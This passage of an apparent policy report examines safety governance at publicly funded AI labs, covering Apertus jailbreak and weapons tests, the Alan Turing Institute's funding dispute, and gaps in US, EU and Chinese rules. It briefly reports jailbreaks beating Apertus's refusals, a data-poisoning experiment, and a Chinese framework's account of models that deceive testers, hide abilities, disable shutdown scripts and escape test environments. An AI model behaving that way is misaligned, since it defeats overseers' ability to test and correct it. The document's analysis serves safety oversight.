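| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.1 | 10.1 |

Apertus usually refuses an openly harmful request, but simple jailbreaks get past its refusals more than a third of the time. The developers had declared jailbreak resistance out of scope. They argued that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards through further training, so whoever runs the model has to add protection around it. That argument is reasonable for determined attackers, but many harmful users would never retrain a model, and the results for EuroLLM show that an open model can resist ordinary jailbreaks much better than Apertus does.

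In manual tests, the team allowed for the removal of safeguards by jailbreaking Apertus before asking it how to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons from household materials. Apertus gave fragments of instructions with some worrying ingredients, but nothing more useful than what people can quickly find elsewhere. The testers also showed it recipes that experts recognise as dangerous, to see whether it could predict what the recipes would produce, but it gave only general warnings.

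These results are reassuring, but outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests were without knowing how many prompts the testers tried or what would have counted as a failure. Someone with laboratory training might also get more from the model than the "moderately sophisticated" user the team had in mind.

The team also checked military tactics, medical misinformation and false claims about private people. Apertus resisted confirming dangerous medical beliefs, but less reliably in languages with little training data. The developers decided this weakness did not justify holding back the release, partly because other open models did worse.

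Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported no tests of whether the model could carry out a cyberattack, as opposed to whether it refused to help with one, and no tests for deception or self-replication. They explained that they had chosen which risks to test manually based on the purpose of the first release, which was to demonstrate what the model could do.

### Version 1.5

The second report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), lists a wider range of manual tests before release, including tests for offensive cybersecurity and for instructions hidden in images or audio, which the new version can process. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card for the smaller model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, also lists WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and a benchmark of multilingual jailbreaks.

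The weights came out on 24 July, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5*, and the technical report followed in October. The model card named the benchmarks and promised the results "in the coming weeks", so for more than two months people could download the model without seeing its safety scores on the card. If a score had then turned out to be bad, it would have been too late to recall the copies already downloaded.

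Xu and colleagues also released the 70-billion-parameter model without the final round of charter training they gave the 8-billion-parameter model. Other stages may have taught the larger model some of the same principles. But if the charter matters for safety, the larger model needs it more because it is more capable.

Outside users tested version 1.5 in 2026, mainly for usefulness. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried it in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Its head of generative AI projects told Ibrahim that the model followed instructions better than its predecessor and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information. But commercial models were still better at keeping every part of an answer faithful to the sources.

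Apertus is far behind the strongest models. On GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions where guessing would score about 25%, the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 30.6%. Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that anyone could already download, scored 59.6%. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. His colleague Damiano Binaghi said that version 1.5 had improved but was still behind other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. The best closed models were even further ahead, including the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face that same summer.

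### Openness as a form of accountability

The initiative argues that language models are becoming infrastructure and that public institutions should offer an alternative to depending on a few companies. Xu and colleagues count five kinds of openness: weights, data, code, training recipes and values. Outsiders can use these to check the developers' claims. For example, a newspaper that opted out can search for its articles in the training data, and a researcher who suspects that a late training stage weakened the model's refusals can test the versions from before and after that stage.

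Academic habits helped here. The developers described the failures of their own method for limiting memorisation, and both reports include a statement of who contributed what. The safety results are also more detailed than one would expect if partners in joint projects tend to leave testing to each other, though the three institutions may have agreed in advance who would do the testing.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues put a small amount of synthetic text into the Apertus training data to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that makes a model misbehave. They then released the model to the public, and the canton of Ticino now uses a version of it to translate sensitive government documents. There is no sign that the experiment harmed anyone, and the developers published the planted text. If a closed company had done the same, outsiders would probably never have heard about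 it. But disclosing an experiment afterward is different from having someone decide beforehand whether to run it on a model meant for public use.

Critics of Apertus have mostly complained about its performance. Ibrahim reports that early users called it "unusable". Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which chose Apertus for its openness, said that being truly open source rules out some data and so reduces performance. Performance also matters for safety research because, although outsiders can study Apertus in more detail than almost any other model, some of the behaviour that worries them most may appear only in much stronger ones.

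Openness also leaves the developers with little control. People who download version 1.5 must accept a usage policy and share their email address, so the team can send them updates. The team advises them to replace the weights every six months, partly because it handles requests to delete personal data through new releases, but nobody has to follow this advice. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred modified versions, and the download count has passed four million. Many of those downloads are probably repeats or brief trials, but the team cannot warn users it doesn't know about.

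| Sign | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety framework with thresholds | Unknown; the charter sets no conditions for a release |
| Safety results for its own models | Benchmarks and manual weapons tests for version 1.0; a wider list of tests for 1.5 |
| Person or board able to stop a release | Unknown |
| Staff or budget for safety | Unknown |
| Channels for raising concerns | A public page for reporting bad outputs; unknown for staff |
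| Independent checks | Outsiders can inspect data, code and weights; unknown whether any tested for severe risks before release |

### Does a weaker model need fewer tests?

It is arguably reasonable for the Swiss developers to do less testing than OpenAI, because someone who wants help with a weapon has little reason to choose Apertus when stronger open models are free. A similar proposal on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI law, would limit the law's extra duties for the most powerful models to risks specific to frontier models.

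However, a model that is behind overall can still lead in one ability. Apertus learned from text in more than 1,800 languages and translates Romansh, a small Swiss language, better than Llama 3.3 does. It could therefore be unusually good at writing propaganda for small language communities, which often have few people checking for it. The developers tested for this risk and judged it acceptable because detection software caught the text in the languages they tried, and because in the smallest languages the model made enough mistakes for readers to notice. The second reason weakens as the model's language skills improve, and improving them is one of the project's main aims.

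The general argument may not last either. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 × 10¹¹ per token. At that rate, the 17 trillion tokens used to train version 1.5 bring the total to about 7.6 × 10²⁴, and a model of this size would reach the threshold at around 22 trillion tokens. The initiative plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027, which could exceed the threshold if it is larger or trained on much more data.

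## The Alan Turing Institute and its government funder

The Alan Turing Institute in London is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It does not build frontier models, so it has not had to make release decisions like those in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi. It is a useful comparison because its supervision is unusually public. When the British government used its funding to redirect the institute in 2025, reviews, letters and parliamentary answers documented the dispute. There seems to be no similar record for the Chinese or Emirati institutes.

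### A charity that depends on government money

Universities founded the institute in 2015 with the government's backing, and it added AI to its work two years later. It is a charity, so its trustees, not a minister, are legally in charge. But Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports that most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government. The trustees could have refused a minister's request, but they would have struggled to replace that money if the government had withdrawn it.

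The institute's core grant, which pays for rent, management and some research, comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In 2023 a panel of mostly outside experts reviewed the institute for the council. According to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel admired much of the research but found it hard to tell how the institute had spent the core grant. Each board member could veto decisions, which made change slow. The founding universities still had a lot of influence through the board, although they no longer paid core funding.

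The panel set four conditions for further core funding: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a business plan with performance indicators, and a five-year financial plan. All four concerned how the institute was run, and none required it to drop a subject. The panel also criticised the funder for setting the core grant one year at a time, which had prevented long-term planning, and recommended at least five years of funding at no less than £15 million a year. The institute rewrote its constitution and received £100 million for 2024 to 2029.

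The panel noted that no single part of the institute approved advice or technology before others used it under the Turing name. It also wanted the institute to build its findings on ethics into its own research programmes "as a matter of course". The same gap between safety research and safety practice appears in Shanghai, though the Turing's projects carried much smaller risks. The panel also warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation, two years before a minister asked for more defence work.

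### Cuts and staff letters before the minister's letter

The institute had already decided to narrow its work. In its March 2023 strategy, Turing 2.0, it chose three "grand challenges": defence and national security, the environment, and health. In April 2025 its chief scientist said only 22 of its 104 projects would continue, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

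Many staff had lost confidence in their leaders by then. *Alan Turing Institute faces toxic culture accusations* (Faragher, 2025) reports that about 180 of them signed a letter in 2024 after the institute appointed four men to senior posts. At the end of that year, 93 signed a second letter, which expressed no confidence in the leadership. The second letter may have had fewer signatures because fewer people were unhappy or because more were afraid to sign.

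In May 2025 a member of the House of Lords listed further signs of trouble: the chief technology officer and three of the four science and innovation directors had resigned, and staff had written of a "catastrophic decline in trust" (reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*, 2025).

All of this happened before the government intervened in July, so the minister's letter cannot have caused the first cuts. The institute's leaders may, however, already have known what the government wanted.

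### The July 2025 letter

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chairman, Doug Gurr, in July 2025. He wanted the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, and suggested changing its leadership team. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes Kyle's view that its non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

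According to the BBC, Kyle wrote that the institute should continue to receive the money it needed to carry out its reforms, but that further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" he had described. He also said its longer-term funding might be reviewed in 2026, two years into a five-year grant. Civil Society reported that he expected the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on government money from 2026–27.

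Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding. The passages quoted in the press are milder. In them he promises money for the reforms and makes only later investment conditional. But the difference is small for someone deciding whether to start a four-year project. The 2023 panel had wanted long-term funding so that the institute could plan, and a minister was able to unsettle those plans without cancelling the grant.

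The government continued to call the institute independent. In a parliamentary answer of 10 July, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a junior minister said that Kyle had proposed the new direction and that the institute was handling the change internally. This was legally accurate, but it left out the pressure that came with government funding.

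### The complaint and the changes of leadership

In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They raised eight concerns and said that government threats over funding had put the institute in danger of collapse. The Guardian reported that they also accused the trustees of failing in core legal duties. They complained anonymously, citing a "well-founded fear of retaliation", according to a BBC report carried by Capital Business, *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* (2025). The commission said it was assessing the concerns and had not decided whether to open a formal investigation. The institute said it had not seen the complaint.

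Staff had earlier sent a whistleblowing complaint to UKRI, which passed it to the institute instead of investigating it directly. The institute says an investigation of that complaint found no concerns. A funder may have good reasons not to run a charity's internal inquiries, but staff who distrusted their managers would probably not have found this reassuring.

Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that the institute publicly agreed on 15 August to "step up" its defence work. But Gurr said in a letter, quoted in Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*, that defence should not be the "sole focus". The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September. Kyle moved to another post in a cabinet reshuffle that month, but the government's policy stayed the same.

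In October, *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (Horton, 2025) described a new programme that still covered the environment and health as well as defence. UKRI's next review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* (April 2026), praises the institute's science but calls its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". They also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, which had apparently lapsed during the upheaval. UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and "critical success factors", which independent assessors would then examine.

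Gurr left in spring 2026 to chair the competition regulator. The new chief executive, George Williamson, had run the government unit that builds devices for British spy agencies. Reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money by 30 November, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

It is unclear whether any of the success factors concern safety. In September 2025, a member of the Lords asked how the institute was doing against its performance indicators. The minister replied that the institute needed a more focused model, but gave no figures (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

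### What happened to work on safety, ethics and online harms

The number of projects fell sharply, but the published totals do not separate ethics or safety from other subjects. The April 2025 plan implied that 82 projects would end. Computer Weekly later reported 78, while the member of the Lords who spoke in May mentioned at least 21 closures. These figures may count different things, since The Stack reported that projects would be "closed, completed or spun out". A project that finishes on schedule or moves to a university is a much smaller loss than one that stops halfway.

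The same speaker asked whether the institute would keep its leading role in advising on AI ethics. In reply, the minister listed four themes (health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI) and did not mention ethics. Later in the debate he said the AI Standards Hub and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security would continue, so some policy work survived the first cuts.

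Some subjects remain in the institute's plans under a different description. Its earlier work included surveys on misinformation and deepfakes and, according to its strategy (Alan Turing Institute, 2023), guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector. Its 2026 plans appear in its October job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, and in an interview with Williamson summarised in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026).

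| Subject | Earlier work | Place in the 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and human rights | Public-sector guidance; a human rights assessment that the Council of Europe adopted | Not among the research areas in the advertisement |
| False information online | Surveys of the public's experience of misinformation and deepfakes | Spotting state-backed disinformation, as part of national resilience |
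| Testing and understanding AI models | Research on verifying the fairness of models | Evaluation and interpretability research, as part of sovereign language modelling |

Relabelling a project can also change its research. A team studying false posts during an election as part of a project on online harms might examine every widely shared falsehood, including those that British politicians spread. If the project were relabelled as national resilience, the team might keep the same staff and software but look only for false posts from foreign governments. To measure how much work the institute relabelled, an outsider would need each project's budget, staff and research questions from before and after the change, which the public totals don't include.

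The move towards security isn't necessarily bad for work on severe risks. Ethics research often concerns fairness, privacy and rights, while defence researchers have more reason to study cyberattacks and weapons. The British government had already made a similar move when it renamed its model-testing body, the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The renaming relied on a distinction that Chinese officials can avoid, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

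Loss of control is harder to class as "security". Williamson told The Guardian that he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity. Someone can doubt those numbers and still want careful tests, so his comment is weak evidence of what the institute will do.

The government also spends its money for testing advanced models elsewhere. In October 2026 it announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the Turing's five-year core grant. A decline in safety work at the Turing would therefore not mean that Britain as a whole was doing less.

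### Plans to train models

The institute now intends to train its own language models. Williamson says it cannot match the budgets of the big laboratories but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. The October advertisement describes "medium-scale pre-training", agents, and versions that run on limited hardware. It presents sovereign models partly as a way to scrutinise frontier systems well enough for "robust AI safety".

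The same research theme covers training and evaluating the models. If one leader is responsible for both, the people testing a model may depend on the person who wants it finished, as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme. The advertisement does not say who would approve a release. Some of the work may also happen in classified settings, where outsiders could not see the test results and staff could not lawfully show a journalist what worried them.

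| Sign | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety framework with thresholds | Unknown |
| Safety results for its own models | Unknown; the sovereign models are still a plan |
| Person or board able to stop a release | The 2023 panel found no single approval function; unknown since then |
| Staff or budget for safety | Ethics staff in 2023; current number and budget unknown |
| Channels for raising concerns | Staff wrote to managers, the funder and the regulator; some feared retaliation |
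| Independent checks | Published reviews of the institute, but none of a model |

### Was the pressure justified?

The government had good grounds for demanding reform. Two years before Kyle's letter, the 2023 panel had found weak financial oversight and slow decisions, and had heard complaints that the institute duplicated universities' work. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further and wanted the government to dismantle and rebuild the institute, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025), however, attributed the complaints to staff aggrieved that the institute had cut their projects.

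Some complainants may have been protecting their jobs. About 50 of the institute's more than 400 employees were at risk of redundancy, which gave them a reason to attack the plan, but they are also likely to know what it would destroy. Because the complainants were anonymous, outsiders cannot check who had something to gain.

But evidence of poor management does not justify every instruction a minister gives. The 2023 panel's conditions would have left the institute free to continue its work on ethics, health or the environment if it managed that work well, whereas Kyle wanted to change what it studied. Defence may well be the right priority for public money, but the panel's criticisms of vetoes and accounts do not show that it is.

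The staff's fear of retaliation matters even if nobody retaliated. Suppose an engineer at the institute discovers that its new language model gives usable instructions for attacking a water company's control system. The demonstration for the ministry is next week, and the ministry will soon review the institute's funding. The engineer knows that colleagues could lose their jobs if the demonstration is delayed, and that the funder passed an earlier complaint back to the institute. The engineer would be tempted to keep quiet even if nobody had made a threat.

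The complaints were about leadership, governance and funding. They are evidence about culture, because an employee with a safety concern would probably have to use the same channels, but they do not show that staff hid a safety problem. An anonymous survey of all staff would be better evidence, since it would include those who were content and those who were too afraid to complain.

### Institutes whose supervision is not public

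The Turing case shows that a government can redirect an institute it neither owns nor directly manages. Kyle needed no new law, and within weeks the institute agreed to do more defence work. Chinese cities have similar power, because the national rules for new-type R&D institutions direct local governments to adjust their support after evaluating performance. A city official could use that power to demand faster releases or more safety tests.

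This case cannot show how often that happens. Britain has a charity regulator, parliamentary questions and newspapers that publish leaked letters, so a dispute there is more likely to become known. The public dispute in London may also mean that British staff feel freer to complain than staff elsewhere. The lack of public complaints from institutes in Beijing or Abu Dhabi could mean that supervisors rarely interfere, that institutes comply without being threatened, or that staff have nowhere safe to complain. Outsiders would need to see the supervising body's instructions and evaluations, and interview staff confidentially, to know which explanation is right.

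## Outside rules, ratings and grants for laboratories that are not companies

The British government could redirect the Alan Turing Institute because it provided most of the institute's funding. Outsiders can influence how seriously a state-backed institute takes safety mainly through laws, public ratings and research grants. But most laws and ratings for advanced AI were designed for companies, and they may not cover an institute that earns too little, is a university or never sells anything.

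### California and New York

California's governor approved SB 53, a law on severe risks from the largest AI models, in September 2025. A California Assembly committee described the bill in its analysis as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

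Large developers have the main safety duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them. But the act's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

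It is unclear whether a government grant counts as revenue. The rule on affiliates is also hard to apply to state bodies. It adds up the revenues of organisations under common control, which, read literally, might include every company the institute's government owns. The legislature was probably thinking of corporate groups, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is high for a public institute. Training the first large Apertus model took about a fifteenth of that. At the same efficiency, its Swiss team would need every processor in the Alps supercomputer for nearly a year to reach the threshold.

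New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that align it with California's law, and New York's financial services department will enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that both states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

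Unlike California's law, New York's exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing centre that resembles a state-backed hybrid institute. The state funds the centre together with universities and private donors.

MBZUAI, ETH Zurich and EPFL are universities, but it is unclear whether New York would accept foreign accreditation or treat the public release of a general-purpose model as academic research. The Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese institutes are not universities. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the law covers models that operate even partly in New York, so these institutes could come under it if they trained a large enough model. MultiState adds that the final version excludes "distilled" models, meaning models trained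 to imitate a larger one.

### Where the EU's research exemption ends

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold, and its definition of a provider includes public authorities. It has two research exemptions. One covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

An institute that keeps a model on its own computers for a study is therefore exempt. Once it posts the weights for anyone to use, including businesses, it can hardly claim that research is the model's sole purpose. The Act's preamble lists direct download as one way to put a model on the market, and even a free model can count.

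The institute could still argue that it isn't engaged in a "commercial activity", which the definition of market supply requires. Under EU product law, the answer generally depends on the case, and a non-profit's activity can count as commercial. The argument would be weak for an institute whose partners sell services based on its model, as Swisscom does with Apertus and AI71 does with Falcon.

Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's paperwork unless they exceed its systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Providers of models above that threshold must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

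An institute that builds on someone else's model may have fewer duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained it on 5 trillion more to make Intern-S1. If each token took about the same computation, the extra training was roughly 14% of the original. The laboratory could therefore train the model on a lot of chemistry and biology without becoming a provider under this test.

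### An institute with no revenue and a very capable model

Suppose a government gives a research institute free use of a national supercomputer. The institute has no revenue and no affiliates. It uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model as capable as the best model from a company with $2 billion in revenue. Both then release their models' weights worldwide.

| Duty | Company | Institute |
|---|---|---|
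| California: publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| California: publish summaries of risk assessments | Yes | No |
| California: publish basic facts about the model | Yes | Yes |
| California: report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| California: fines under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York: publish a safety framework | Yes | No |
| EU: test for systemic risks and reduce them | Yes | Yes, if the release counts as commercial activity |

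A company's revenue doesn't make its model more dangerous. Revenue thresholds are usually meant to spare small firms the cost of compliance, but an institute that can afford 2 × 10²⁶ operations can also afford safety tests. If better methods let the institute build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the California and New York laws wouldn't apply to it at all, though the model would still be above the EU's threshold.

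A European fine would also be hard to collect from an institute in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, which may have no office or money in Europe. MBZUAI is a partial exception in the United States, because its Institute of Foundation Models has a laboratory in Silicon Valley. If a future K2 model crossed California's computing threshold, safety staff there could probably rely on SB 53's protection against retaliation.

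Britain has fewer outside rules. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed gaps in the country's controls on advanced AI, including the lack of statutory access to models, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous work. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for releases that developers cannot reverse. These gaps would matter for the Turing if it carries out its plan to train language models.

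### Binding rules in China

China's science ministry and nine other government bodies issued science and technology ethics review measures that took effect in December 2023. The measures bind universities, research institutes and companies, whatever their revenue.

An organisation that works in an ethically sensitive area must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including outsiders and experts in ethics and law. Researchers apply to the committee before they start a project. The committee weighs the risks against the benefits and can approve the project, require changes or reject it. It reviews approved projects again, normally at least once a year.

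Projects on a special list also need a second review by outside experts. The list includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for situations that put safety or health at risk. BIGAI's hospital monitor or a self-directed robot might count as the second kind. A language model that is good at chemistry does not clearly fit either category.

An institute's ethics committee could stop a project, but it makes its main decision before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Suppose a committee approves a model for designing medicines, and a year later the model also turns out to be good at designing poisons. The follow-up review lets the committee step in, but only if someone has tested the model for this and the committee sees the result before the weights go online. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft ethics measures for AI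 that included controllability among their principles.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus mainly on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive content, according to Kristy Loke (in Graylin and colleagues). The rules exempt research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it as a service to the Chinese public. They may therefore not apply to an institute that only publishes a model's weights, even though they apply to a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot.

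The revised Cybersecurity Law's clause on AI creates no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In a paper summarised in *AI Safety in China #26*, two law scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models and track their spread. They proposed a permanent centre to do both, which would fill a gap for institutes that release their models openly.

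### The national safety framework of 2026

On 14 September 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), government agencies, research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Like its predecessors, version 3.0 is guidance, not law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) nonetheless thought version 2.0 could preview future standards and possibly regulations.

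TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is surprisingly direct about loss of control for a body that mostly deals with cybersecurity. The committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people might be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of progress. It describes models that obtain permissions and resources without approval, deceive the people testing them and hide their real abilities. It also cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

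The committee also addresses open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. For robots, it warns that a wrong decision by the underlying model could injure people, and that one robot's failure could spread to others in its group. BIGAI could use these warnings to design tests for its robots.

However, the committee calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. *Anquan* is broad enough that an institute could address the framework's risks by buying Chinese chips, without ever testing whether its model deceives evaluators.

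The framework includes guidelines for model developers. Any institute can adopt them now, whatever its revenue, but the law does not require it to.

### Safety as compliance

At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of their own. Developers told him that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome.

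If he is right, what the rules cover matters a great deal. For example, an engineer with one week left before a release might know that a regulator will check how the model answers questions about politics, but that nobody will check whether it can help make a nerve agent. The engineer would spend the whole week on politics, but would spend part of it testing for nerve agent risks if the regulator checked those too. A laboratory that only complies could still be fairly safe under good rules.

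Graylin relied on conversations with people he doesn't name, and his conclusion covers laboratories in general, including companies. It only partly fits the Shanghai AI Laboratory. No known rule requires its researchers to publish on deception or self-replication, so they presumably think the work matters or see some other reward in it. But the Intern reports include no severe-risk tests, as one would expect from a laboratory that does only what the rules require when it releases a model.

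Official interest in loss of control has grown. President Xi Jinping mentioned it in his speech to the same conference, his first known reference to this risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The contributor who noted this was not sure that China's leaders share Western researchers' worry about models with the wrong goals. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

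The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Its first published results that year covered only part of the new list. Companies also choose whether to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how CAICT invites them to register for its assessments and then issues certificates.

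Other evidence suggests that the concern is limited. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that when American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) attributes some of the scepticism to confidence that the state could shut down the AI, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. None of these measures would work on an open model that people abroad had already downloaded.

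Officials have therefore expressed concern in speeches, guidance and voluntary tests, but apparently no binding rule requires testing for loss of control. Graylin's finding makes this distinction important, because laboratories that treat safety as compliance have little reason to act on guidance. The standards committee's new AI safety group, which the Shanghai laboratory's director chairs, could change that if regulators made its standards compulsory. The group's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, safeguards, data protection and services that imitate people, but do not mention biological or chemical weapons.

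### Ratings that mostly leave institutes out

Public ratings can put pressure on developers that no law covers, but only if the ratings include those developers. The Future of Life Institute's index includes none of these institutes. METR's comparison of safety frameworks covers only developers that have published a framework that meets its criteria. The only finding from either organisation about any of the institutes seems to be METR's note that the Technology Innovation Institute lacks a framework, which is not based on testing a model.

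Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is more promising because it tests models directly, so developers can receive a score without publishing anything about safety. According to summaries on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August, the platform reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

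It is unclear whether the monitor covers Intern, K2, Falcon or any other model from these institutes. Concordia AI could easily include them, since their weights are free to download. It co-wrote the Shanghai laboratory's safety framework with the laboratory, so a second evaluator should check any score it gives an Intern model.

CAICT's tests are less useful to outsiders because the academy has usually published results without naming the systems. A reader can learn that many systems carry out malicious tasks, but not which ones. An institute with a bad score would face no public embarrassment, though its supervising body might see the result.

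Raters concentrate on companies partly because more people use their models. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves the institutes with little to gain from better safety practice. MBZUAI published details of its K2 models' failures and the Shanghai laboratory published none for Intern-S1-Pro, but neither affects a rating in any major index.

### Who pays for safety research

China had no known major state investment in AI safety research in 2024. The research has grown a lot since then. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and 11 key research groups. Concordia AI's July 2026 report counted 57 papers in April 2026 and 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory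 co-authored about one in ten papers.

The nearly fourfold rise is only a rough measure, because it compares a six-month average with a single month. It also counts papers rather than funding, and a professor can write a safety paper on an ordinary university salary, without a safety grant.

The Chinese state clearly pays for some of this work, since it backs the Shanghai laboratory, BIGAI's safety laboratory and Beijing's separate safety institutes. But there seems to be no public figure for its total spending, or for the share of any institute's budget that goes to safety. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the state has invested heavily or researchers have simply moved to a fashionable subject.

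Independent researchers have fewer options. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk in October 2026, said they have "basically no money". He blamed limited philanthropy and a shortage of full-time posts, and argued that the rules for non-profits favour work inside established institutions. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the statistics don't separate AI safety from other subjects. A foreign foundation must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account.

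This affects the institutes as well as the independents. If almost every Chinese safety researcher works for a university or a state-backed body, few people can criticise a state-backed model without risking their funding. Outside criticism may then have to come from a rival institute, a company or a researcher abroad.

Some other governments publish the size of their grants. The US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners, for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Both programmes fund safety research in general. A university could win a grant from either and still release its own language model without testing it.

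A funder that wanted to improve safety practice would have to attach conditions to the money for the model itself. For example, a city giving an institute 200 million yuan to train a model could set aside 4 million for outside testers, let another body choose them, and withhold the last 20 million until the testers published their results. The institute would then lose money by skipping the tests, and the testers would not depend on the team that wanted the model finished. No institute in Beijing, Shanghai, Abu Dhabi or Switzerland seems to have disclosed a grant with such a condition.
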